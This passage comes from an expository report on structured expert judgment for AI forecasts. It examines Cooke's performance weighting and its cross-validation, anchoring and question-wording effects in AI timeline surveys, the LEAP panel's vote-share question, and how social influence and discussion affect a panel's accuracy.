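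Calibration can favour the less useful forecaster. Cooke describes two imaginary experts who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, using the same spread of probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it always rains when the forecast is above 50% and never when it is below. The second expert would be more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and also does better on the quadratic score, a standard measure of accuracy for such forecasts, by 0.835 to 0.665. Cooke offers the difference in scores as proof that rewarding single forecasts and rewarding calibration are different goals.

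### How much ten questions can tell

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, and so few questions make the scores noisy. For example, an expert whose four ranges contain 2, 4, 3 and 1 of the true answers differs from expert A on only one question. Yet if their information scores are equal, A gets 73% of the weight and the other expert gets 27%.

Luck can also hide overconfidence. Suppose one expert's 90% intervals contain the true answer 90% of the time in the long run, and another's only 70% of the time. If their results are independent, the overconfident expert's intervals will contain the true answer on at least as many of ten questions as the well-calibrated expert's about 19% of the time.

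In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2014) made lack of statistical power one of their main objections to Cooke's method. According to Williams and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe argued that ten questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke (2015) replied, in a paper with the same title, that they had ignored the large body of public data on how experts and pooled judgments perform.

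The chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with so few test questions. Expert A's T is the smallest possible with ten questions, so the exact probability of a T at least that large is 1, but the standard calculation gives 0.83. In simulations by Hanea and Nane, the approximation was good with 100 questions, which is more than any panel would answer. They suggest at least 15 test questions for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions.

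Ten questions are still enough to identify an expert like B. The true answer would fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals on six or more of the ten questions only about once in 7,000 tests. Low statistical power is therefore a much stronger objection to fine distinctions among reasonably good experts than to marking down very bad ones. An analyst concerned about power could use the test only to exclude those who fail, and weight everyone else equally.

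### Whether honest answers pay

A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Clemen (2008) asked in *Comments* whether Cooke's weights give experts a reason to be honest about each quantity.

Cooke proved the weaker result that the weights are asymptotically strictly proper for average probabilities. The proof compares two experts over a growing number of independent questions. The expected calibration score approaches a positive value, close to one half when the cut-off is low, if an expert's stated bin probabilities match the expert's beliefs, and zero if they don't. The information score can't make up the difference because it stays between fixed limits in the proof, so with enough questions, an expert gets a higher expected weight by stating bin probabilities honestly.

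No number is given for "enough" questions, and ten may be too few. The guarantee also covers only the average over a set of questions, so an expert can score well with dishonest answers. Suppose each of ten seed questions asks for a percentage that certainly lies between 1 and 99. An expert who knows nothing more can answer 1, 99 and 99.5 on four questions, which puts the truth in the second bin, and 0.5, 1 and 99 on another four, which puts it in the third. On the last two, the expert gives three numbers above 99 for one question and three below 1 for the other. The four bins then contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, which earns the maximum calibration score. The information score can be about 2.4, twice that of someone who honestly answers 60, 70 and 80.

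Cooke accepts in *Building on Foundations* that experts could in theory game the system, but says this would be easy to spot. He recalls only one expert in all his applications whose business interests seemed to be shaping the answers. He is surely right about a trick this crude, since anyone who looked at the answers would see it.

A harder case is an expert who answers the seed questions honestly, earns a high weight and then deliberately skews the target answer, because the seed scores can't reveal this. Analysts can make such skewing harder by mixing the target questions with seed questions about events that haven't happened yet, since experts often recognise questions about the past as tests.

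### When one expert takes all the weight

In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, the best pool consisted of one panel member, and the organisers used only that person's distributions.

One of these studies concerned office rents in Dutch cities. Five experts answered 16 seed questions. A portfolio manager with a calibration score of 0.33 received all the weight, while another expert who scored 0.15 received none. Cooke and Goossens then recalculated the panel's combined forecast with each seed question removed in turn. It changed substantially in 8 of the 16 cases, by about as much as the experts differed from one another.

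Hanea and Nane reply that an expert with zero weight still has value. Every expert's answers help set the range for each question, and in most cases, they argue, the weighted experts have already supplied the same knowledge. Cooke adds that the zero-weight experts show how well the result would hold up if the panel lost a member. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps if the excluded experts had a different view of the target question. On a question about AI, the only person who expects a threshold to be reached within a year might lose all weight in the forecast because of bad luck on one seed question.

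Analysts can limit the concentration of weight. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of the panels on volcanoes, prefers to set the cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke says this isn't quite consistent with the theory behind the scores but has worked well in practice. It doesn't help much when calibration scores are as far apart as A's and B's, because the lower-scoring expert still gets only 0.2% of the weight.

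Cooke's general answer to such complaints, in *Building on Foundations*, is that combining experts is an engineering problem. A bicycle obeys Newton's laws, but nobody can derive its design from them. By that standard, the method needs a record of good performance more than a proof. Cooke and Goossens state that no theorem shows performance weights to be better than equal weights, and that it is easy to invent cases where they are worse. Performance weights also did worse in a real study with a panel on ammonia. Their combined score on the ten seed questions was 0.18, compared with 0.30 for equal weights, even though the analysts had used those same questions to set the performance weights.

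## Experiments on anchoring, question wording and herding

Cooke's weights can reduce the influence of a poor forecaster, but they cannot correct an error that biases the whole panel in the same direction. Experimenters have produced such errors just by showing people a number or other people's estimates before they answered, or by asking the same question in a different form.

### How far a number pulls an estimate

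*Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes the best-known anchoring experiment. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

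Psychologists often measure the effect with an anchoring index, the gap between the two groups' answers divided by the gap between the two anchors. Here it is 20/55, or 36%. It would be 0% if people ignored the anchors.

Expertise gives limited protection against anchoring. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale showed estate agents in Arizona a house and gave them information packets that differed only in the asking price. The agents' valuations had an anchoring index of 41%, not much lower than the 48% for students who had never priced a house. An asking price is some evidence of a house's value, but experts are also influenced by irrelevant numbers. In a 2006 study by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, German lawyers, most of them junior, rolled loaded dice that gave a 3 or a 9 before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled the 9 chose longer sentences.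 In 1981, Edward Joyce and Gary Biddle asked one group of professional auditors whether more than 10 in every thousand companies had serious fraud by senior managers, and asked another group whether more than 200 did. Both groups then estimated the number.

| Who answered | Low and high anchors | Answers after each | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's participants | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 36% |
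| Estate agents | $65,900 and $83,900 | $67,811 and $75,190 | 41% |
| German lawyers | 3 and 9 months | 5.3 and 7.8 months | 42% |
| Auditors | 10 and 200 per thousand | 16.5 and 43.1 per thousand | 14% |

The auditors' index is low because 200 per thousand was an extremely high figure, but their estimate still rose 2.6-fold. Their task is the closest to an AI risk panel's because they were judging how common a rare, hidden event was.

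Several of these experiments were small, but anchoring is one of the more secure findings in psychology. When Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a set of classic experiments with more than 6,000 people in 2014, all four anchoring questions produced large effects.

On an AI panel, the anchor could be a company's published forecast or a starting figure from the organisers, such as the 25% baseline that one panel of cyber experts saw. Unlike numbers from a wheel of fortune, these may contain information, so experts should sometimes move towards them. The experiments suggest that experts would also move towards them when they shouldn't, and nobody could tell from the answers which shifts were justified.

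Some evidence suggests that asking experts why an anchor might be wrong reduces its effect. In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked 60 German car experts to value a used car after mentioning a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Valuations differed by about 1,000 marks depending on the price mentioned. When the researchers first asked why that price might be wrong, the difference fell to about 350 marks. A facilitator on an IDEA panel can ask the same question, but only after the experts have made their first private estimates.

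### Limits before the best guess

IDEA's defence against overconfidence is to have experts give their limits before their best guess. This order follows from Tversky and Kahneman's explanation that people are overconfident because they start from a best guess and move too little away from it.

The direct evidence for that order is weak. Richard Block and David Harper tested the explanation in 1991 and found the opposite of what it predicts. People who wrote down a best guess before giving an interval were less overconfident than people who gave only the interval. In 2004 Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that intervals contained the truth more often when people answered separate questions about the low and high ends than when they gave a range all at once. Asking for a middle value as well helped further. Their explanation is that each question makes people search their memory again, and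 a question about the high end brings up reasons for a high answer.

If they are right, IDEA gets most of its benefit from asking separate questions, and their order matters less. The experiments by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues do not settle this, because they varied who set the confidence level. Asking for the limits first takes little effort and probably does no harm, but an organiser should not count on it to remove anchoring.

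### Two ways to ask for a date

Large experiments on forecasts of AI dates have used the experts themselves as subjects. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. The survey ran in autumn 2023 and included a question about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

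The survey randomly assigned each researcher to one of two forms. Researchers with the fixed-years form estimated the probability that machines would reach the milestone by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Those with the fixed-probabilities form estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The date with a 50% chance was 34 years away in the fixed-years group and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group, although a person with settled beliefs would give consistent answers on either form.

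The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight. Using only one form of the question would have given a date of about 2040 or about 2057, depending on the form. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which form is more accurate.

The effect appeared again in a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The survey used the same two question forms and collected forecasts from 296 researchers for a slightly easier milestone, when AI could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. The fixed-probability form produced timelines 57% shorter than the other form, which would turn 40 years into about 17. In a regression that included the researchers' backgrounds and the survey's features, the form of the question was the only significant predictor of the date.

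Anchoring is one plausible cause. A respondent who reads "10, 20 and 50 years" may take 20 years as the middle of the sensible range and give it a middling probability. People may also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100% in the fixed-years form. A researcher who is almost sure that machines will reach the milestone within 50 years may still write 80%, which stretches the curve fitted to the answers toward later dates. Neither survey tested these explanations against each other.

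Asking for cumulative probabilities by fixed years handles "never" best, but because of this effect, a panel that does so should expect later dates than one that asks for quantiles. A sensible precaution is to ask both ways and show each expert any conflict between their answers. For example, an expert who gives a threshold a 40% chance by the end of 2029, but names 2028 as the year by which it has a 50% chance, has to change one of the two. This is practical with a panel of 15 but difficult in a survey of thousands.

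### Every task or every occupation

The same survey produced the 69-year gap between the forecast dates for machines outperforming people at every task (2047) and for the full automation of labour (2116). For the second date, Grace and colleagues asked 774 researchers when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation.

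Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring adoption, but the questionnaire for both groups included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Some respondents may have ignored it.

The two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only respondents who got the question on tasks were told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Those who got the question on occupations had first given dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, which also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

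In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave full automation a 10% chance within 50 years and a 50% chance within 100 years. People could therefore cite the same survey to show that researchers thought AI was distant or that they thought the reverse, depending on which answer they quoted.

Analysts can average over the disagreement but can't remove it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Much of that 55-year range comes from differences between the questions rather than uncertainty about the future.

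AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey round, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives more recent medians from a standing panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median date was 2050. The institute defines it as a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That looks easier to achieve than the 2023 survey's "every task", and the panel answered about two years after that survey, yet its median date is three years later. The difference may come from the people surveyed, the way their answers were combined, or the wording,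 and the published medians are not enough to tell which.

Answers to some questions hold up fairly well when the wording changes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023, three of four versions of a question about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes had a median of 5%, and the fourth had a median of 10%. A doubling matters to someone calculating a risk, but it is small beside the gap of 69 years. By contrast, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which answers differed 750,000-fold depending on whether people gave a percentage or "1 in X". Very small probabilities are notoriously hard to elicit, so this result is a better guide to questions about catastrophic harm in a single year than to probabilities between 20% and 80%, for which it is a poor guide.

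### A share of votes reported as a probability

That critique was mainly about a question on the institute's standing panel, known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) presented the panel's first results. Participants read three long descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, one each for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They then estimated what percentage of the panel's members would, in December 2030, choose each description as the closest to reality.

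The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the report restated as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match rapid progress. But the answers were expected shares of the panel's votes, which can differ from the scenario's probability. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone on the panel will say so, and that otherwise nobody will. Another is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will misjudge it as rapid. Both should answer 23%, even though the first thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and the second thinks it has none.

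The institute asked in this way so that it could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may well disagree about which description fits, but anyone can count votes. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so participants do best by giving the average share they expect across all possible outcomes. Few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey. At least one participant later said he had read the question as asking for a probability, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

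Readers on a discussion forum spotted the problem within days. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the report and its summary, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. This corrects the description but can't supply the probability that many readers wanted. Critics also objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios involved a lot of progress, so anyone who expected very little had no suitable option.

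The error affected one of 18 questions, and the panel's other findings do not depend on it. Still, a well-funded team of forecasting specialists missed it, and so did the reviewers. The later question about general intelligence avoids the error by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree. An analyst can score that answer and read it as a probability, although it is still a probability about the panel's opinion. For a capability threshold, forecasting whether a laboratory trial will produce a stated result would be better than forecasting a vote.

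### Seeing other people's answers

Experts who see one another's estimates can make a different kind of error. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of twelve, the students answered six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or neither, depending on the question.

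When students saw others' answers, their estimates converged but the collective estimate hardly improved. The range of estimates often narrowed until the truth lay near its edge or outside it, and the students became more confident.

Simon Farrell replied the same year that the individual students had become more accurate. Both descriptions can be true, because of an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

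(error of the group mean)² = average of individual (errors)² − variance of the estimates

Suppose five experts predict that AI will reach a capability threshold in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2033 and 2040, and the true date is 2036. Their mean is 2032, four years too early. The mean's squared error, 16, equals the average squared individual error (34.8) minus the variance of the forecasts (18.8). If each expert then moves halfway to the mean, the average squared individual error falls to 20.7 and the variance to 4.7, so the difference is still 16. The individual forecasts are now more accurate on average, but the mean is still four years too early.

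Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more encouraging result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online, put them in groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar. After a first private estimate, people in two of the three conditions saw information from others and revised twice. In the decentralised groups, everyone was connected to four other members and saw their average estimate. In the centralised groups, one person was connected to all the others.

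The decentralised groups' collective estimates became more accurate, but those of the centralised groups improved only if the central person's own estimate moved the group towards the correct answer.

### Why one group learned and the other did not

The shape of the network can't fully explain why Lorenz's groups did badly. Every student in Zurich saw the same information about the others, and nobody had a special position that would have centralised influence.

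A better one comes from looking at who moves. Suppose each expert moves some fraction w of the way from their own estimate x to the group mean. Then:

new mean = old mean − covariance of w and x

If all experts move the same fraction of the way toward the mean, or if the fraction is unrelated to their estimates, the covariance is zero and the mean doesn't change. The answers converge on the old mean whether or not it is accurate, which is roughly what happened in Zurich. The mean improves only if the experts on the opposite side of it from the true value move more than the others.

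Suppose that in the five-expert example, the three experts with the earliest forecasts move halfway while the other two, who are closer to the truth on average, don't move. The mean becomes 2032.9, so the error falls from 4 years to 3.1. If instead only the two with the latest forecasts move halfway, the mean becomes 2031.1 and the error grows to 4.9. Becker and colleagues found the helpful pattern, in which people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise less.

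The result also depends on how the first estimates are spread and on which average people see. In 2022 Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that whether influence helps depends on the distribution of initial estimates together with the centralisation of the network. This matters for forecasts of dates because they have a long tail of late answers. In the example the median is 2030 and the mean is 2032. If the organisers show the panel its mean and everyone moves halfway towards it, the median shifts to 2031 without anyone learning anything. The shift happens to be towards the truth in this example, but it would be away from it if the truth were 2029.

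The better forecasters on an AI panel may not stick to their estimates when others disagree. People estimating sweets in a jar may have some sense of how well they are doing. An AI researcher who forecasts a capability that has never existed gets no such signal, and confidence may reflect seniority or temperament. Influence is also likely to be less equal than in Becker's network. A scientist from a leading laboratory who speaks first can sway the other panellists' estimates disproportionately, which is a good reason to use code names and collect second estimates privately.

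### Rounds of feedback

Delphi's record in experiments is better than Lorenz's result would suggest. Gene Rowe and George Wright, who reviewed the evidence in 1999 and again in 2001, compared Delphi panels with an average of separate answers from people who never interact. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two.

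If Delphi made no difference, the chance of at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons favouring it would be less than 1%. That calculation ignores unpublished studies, and a count of wins doesn't measure the size of the improvement. Rowe and Wright themselves warned that many of the experiments used students instead of experts, asked about facts from almanacs, and gave only statistics as feedback, so they tested a simpler form of Delphi than practitioners use.

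Researchers who defend Delphi have long explained its gains by saying that panels contain "holdouts", who know more and stay near their first answer, and "swingers", who know less and move towards the median. Becker and colleagues later explained their own gains the same way. Rowe and Wright found some support for this explanation in an experiment published in 1996, in which the participants whose first forecasts were most accurate changed them least.

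The same experiment compared three kinds of second round. Some participants simply answered again, some saw statistics on the group's answers, and some saw other members' reasons. Those who saw reasons were less inclined than the others to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. This is a reason not to send an AI panel only the median, which shows where the majority stands. Experts can also check a reason, such as an unreported trial result or a misread definition.

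### What discussion adds

IDEA is built around such an exchange of reasons, and its developers have tested it on questions about real events. In their Great Barrier Reef study, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups. Discussion removed ambiguity from the questions and improved individual and group judgments.

Discussion could make experts less independent. Anca Hanea, Marissa McBride, Mark Burgman and Bonnie Wintle examined this using forecasts of geopolitical events in *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* (2018). They found that independence fell fairly modestly between the first and second estimates, and that accuracy improved enough to make up for it.

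Both studies compare the same people before and after discussion. Between the two answers, participants also had time to think and look things up, and some of the uncertainty about the events may have cleared. To isolate the value of discussion, researchers would need a group that answers twice without it, like the one in Rowe and Wright's experiment. Another caveat is that the people who ran these studies had helped develop the protocol, though this is common in the field.

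A larger experiment fills part of the gap. In a forecasting tournament that also included IDEA's developers, Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work in teams or alone. They reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) that team members were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Participants forecast real events and could update their forecasts for months. However, the teams argued and shared information continuously, much more than an IDEA panel does in its one discussion.

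In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment with a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. People answered general-knowledge questions alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole audience's first answers, probably in part because the groups were separate, so a bad argument in one could not spread to the rest. An organiser with 20 AI experts could copy this by running four small discussions instead of one large one.

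Nearly all of these questions had answers that somebody could look up or would learn within months. The tests are evidence that discussion helps panels correct misreadings and share facts. They are weaker evidence that discussion improves forecasts when the panel has few facts to share, such as forecasts of when AI will first make a decisive contribution to a biological attack.

### How many experts a panel is really worth

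The loss of independence has a price that can be calculated. Suppose each of n experts makes an error with variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

With independent experts the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would do as well as the panel:

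effective number = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For ten experts with a correlation of 0.3, this is 10/3.7, or 2.7. The table gives some other cases.

| Experts on the panel | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is ρ, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent experts. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out limits of this kind in 1985. At a correlation of 0.3, expanding a panel from ten experts to a hundred adds the equivalent of about half an independent expert.

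A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but some correlation is hard to avoid because AI experts read the same benchmark results, use the same few models and follow the same public arguments. An unexpected technical advance or a chip shortage would make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction.

Disagreement within a panel does not reveal a shared error, because a shared error moves every answer in the same direction. Suppose ten experts each have an error with a standard deviation of five years, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.3. Their answers will have a standard deviation of about 4.2 years. An analyst who treats the experts as independent will divide this by √10 and get a standard error of about 1.3 years for the average, when the correct figure is 3.0 years. To estimate the correlation, the analyst needs several questions with known answers.

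The formula also shows when discussion improves a group's estimate. If discussion raises the correlation among ten experts from 0.3 to 0.4, the estimate improves as long as the typical individual error falls by more than about 10%. If the correlation rises to 0.6, individual errors have to fall by more than about 24%. The modest loss of independence that Hanea and colleagues measured suggests that a well-run panel can keep the correlation closer to 0.4 than to 0.6. Lorenz's students, who exchanged numbers without reasons, had little chance of reducing their errors by 24%.

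The usual advice for making experts' errors less correlated is to recruit from several fields, but this may help less than organisers hope. On LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Similar forecasts do not prove that the groups share the same errors, but an economist who learns about AI mostly from the same reports as a computer scientist adds less independent information than the difference in field suggests.

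## Cross-validation of calibration weights

The record of Cooke's method is hard to check because analysts seldom learn the answers to their target questions. Most tests therefore use cross-validation. The researcher holds back some of the seed questions, sets the weights with the rest, and then compares the weighted pool with an equally weighted pool of the same experts on the questions held back. The comparison usually uses the same scores that set the weights, which are calibration, informativeness and their product (the combined score).

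### Testing on the same seeds

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in their 45 studies without holding out any calibration questions. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 44 studies. The performance-weighted pools were more informative in 42 studies, and their calibration was better in 30, worse in 10 and tied in five.

Weights that don't help on new questions could still do well on this test, because the analyst picks the cut-off that gives the best score on the same seed questions.

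### Removing one seed at a time

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested whether performance weights keep their advantage on questions that weren't used to set them. For each seed in 14 of the studies, he set the weights using the other seeds and used the resulting pool to forecast the one left out. He then scored each study's forecasts together. Performance weights won in 9 of the 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, they would win at least nine about 21% of the time. According to Williams and colleagues, Clemen found the performance-weighted pools more informative but less well calibrated.

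Cooke checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but argued that the procedure is biased against performance weights. An expert who did badly on the removed seed question scores better without it, and so gets more weight in the pooled forecast for that question.

Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, illustrates the problem with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pool gives tails only 32%. Whichever toss is removed, the pool gives its actual result 32%. Multiplied together, these ten forecasts give the actual sequence about 1% of the probability that the original pool gave it.

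Cooke's example shows less than he claims, because he chose a sequence with exactly as many heads as tails. If the tosses are independent, the removed toss carries no information about the other nine. So when the score is an average over the tosses, the procedure gives a fair estimate, over many sequences, of how well weights based on nine tosses forecast a tenth. The estimate is too pessimistic for balanced sequences and too optimistic for lopsided ones. Clemen's test may still have some bias, because a calibration score for a set of forecasts is not an average of separate scores.

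Cooke is right that the weights are unstable, but this is a weakness of the weights as well as of the cross-validation test. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, which used 23 seed questions, one expert's weight could range from 41% to 100% depending on which single question was removed.

Cooke's own test used the 13 studies with at least 16 seeds. He set the weights with one half of the seeds, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. By Cooke's published figures, the performance-weighted pools were more informative in 22 comparisons. They were better calibrated in 13, worse in 7 and tied in 6. In the worst case, a panel on how rain washes radioactive material out of the air, the performance-weighted pool's calibration score was 0.0001, against 0.11 for equal weights.

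Cooke gives 0.12% as the probability of a result at least this good if the methods were equally good. That is actually the probability of 21 or more wins; the probability of 20 or more is 0.47%. This is still strong evidence, although the two halves of a study are not independent because they share the same experts.

Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, went back to removing one seed question at a time and found no significant difference between performance weights and equal weights in 40 studies. A year earlier, with 28 studies, they had found a significant advantage for performance weights.

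Cooke disputes their figures, because many of the scores in the earlier paper differ from the published ones even before any seed is removed. For a panel on space debris, the combined score of the weighted pool is 0.000006 in their paper and 0.25 in the original. The original is also problematic because, as Cooke and Goossens admit, the analysts in that early study chose the number of seeds to score that made the pool perform best.

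Cooke also found errors in the code that Franco Flandoli and colleagues used for a test in 2011. The results with better code were not always more favourable to performance weights. For a panel on the volcano Vesuvius, performance weights won narrowly in Flandoli's figures, by 0.377 to 0.365, but lost clearly with checked code, by 0.231 to 0.380.

### Trying every split

Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani tried every possible split into a training set and a test set, so they did not have to choose one. A study with ten seeds has 1,022 such splits. In their results, published in 2014, performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies. Some of the 62 were parts of larger studies that the researchers had divided to reduce computing time. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, excluded those parts and any studies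 that were also in their own newer collection. Performance weights still did better in 31 of the remaining 40.

Colson and Cooke then tested 33 studies carried out since 2006. They pointed out that weights based on only a few seeds are erratic and unlike those a real panel would use, so their main test set the weights with 80% of the seeds and scored the pools on the other 20%. With ten seeds, for example, they trained on eight, tested on two, and averaged the results over all 45 ways of choosing the two. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this test to 49 studies with 530 experts.

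| Test | Seeds used for scoring | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens | The same seeds that set the weights | 44 of 45 |
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 |
| Lin and Cheng | One at a time | No significant difference in 40 studies |
| Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani | Every possible split | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 42 of 49 |

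The rows overlap because the 49 studies include the 33 and several tests drew on the original 45. Even so, 42 wins in 49 would be very unlikely if the weights made no difference to the combined score.

The advantage of performance weighting varies a great deal between panels. On the seed questions used to set the weights, a panel on surgical procedures had a combined score of 0.61 with performance weights and 0.36 with equal weights. On held-back seed questions, its score with performance weights was less than half its score with equal weights. Performance weighting helps most when the panel includes a very well calibrated expert. In studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was typically 2.1 times that of the equally weighted pool, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies.

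Colson and Cooke suggest cross-validating the weights for each new panel and considering equal weights if performance weights do better only on the seed questions used to set them. This is sensible, but with ten seed questions the result for a single panel will be noisy.

### Narrower, but less well calibrated

In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, performance-weighted pools typically had 3.36 times the combined score of equally weighted pools on the seed questions used to set the weights, but only 1.44 times on the seed questions held back. All of the remaining advantage came from narrower distributions. The performance-weighted pools' information score was about double that of the equally weighted pools, which corresponds to intervals roughly half as wide, but their calibration score was about a quarter lower.

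In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on held-out seed questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues call this loss modest, and it is small compared with the variation among individual experts, whose scores can differ by factors of thousands.

But a test on two questions barely detects even serious overconfidence. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the truth 88% of the time would score 0.54 on average, and one whose intervals contain it 74% of the time would score 0.43. These figures assume that the questions are independent and that the forecaster is as likely to be too high as too low. They are only illustrative, because the studies used different numbers of seed questions and some of the gap may come from medians that were off to one side. Still, a "modest" gap could mean that the pool's intervals miss the truth about twice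 as often as the plain average's do.

In the combined score, doubling information offsets halving calibration. A developer planning security work has no reason to weigh the two that way. A forecast that AI will reach a threshold between 2029 and 2032 is more useful than a forecast of 2027 to 2036, but not if AI reaches the threshold in 2027.

### Whether the medians are closer

Cooke's method does not reward experts for medians close to the truth, and evidence is mixed on whether it produces better medians. Cooke mentions work from 1996 that found no significant difference between the two kinds of weights. Eggstaff and his co-authors found the weighted pool's median closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions.

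The 75 million predictions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each additional seed doubles the number of possible splits. If every held-back answer in every split counts as a prediction, a study with ten seeds supplies 5,110 predictions, and a single study with 22 seeds, the most in the data, supplies about 46 million. The 74% therefore mostly describes a few panels with many seeds.

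Cooke and colleagues compared the medians of pooled distributions with a simpler forecast, the mean of the experts' medians. The simpler forecast's errors were typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted pool. The paper describes these results as error reductions of 65% and 46%, but the correct figures are 39% and 32%. The performance-weighted pool's typical error was only about 12% smaller than the equally weighted pool's. Even 12% probably overstates the advantage, because the researchers appear to have set the weights using the same seed questions on which they measured the errors.

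Most of the improvement thus came from averaging the experts' probabilities instead of their medians, and averaging probabilities requires no seed questions. For one seed question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The mean of their medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to the correct answer of 200. Cooke and colleagues did not test the median of the experts' medians, which would also have limited the effect of extreme answers.

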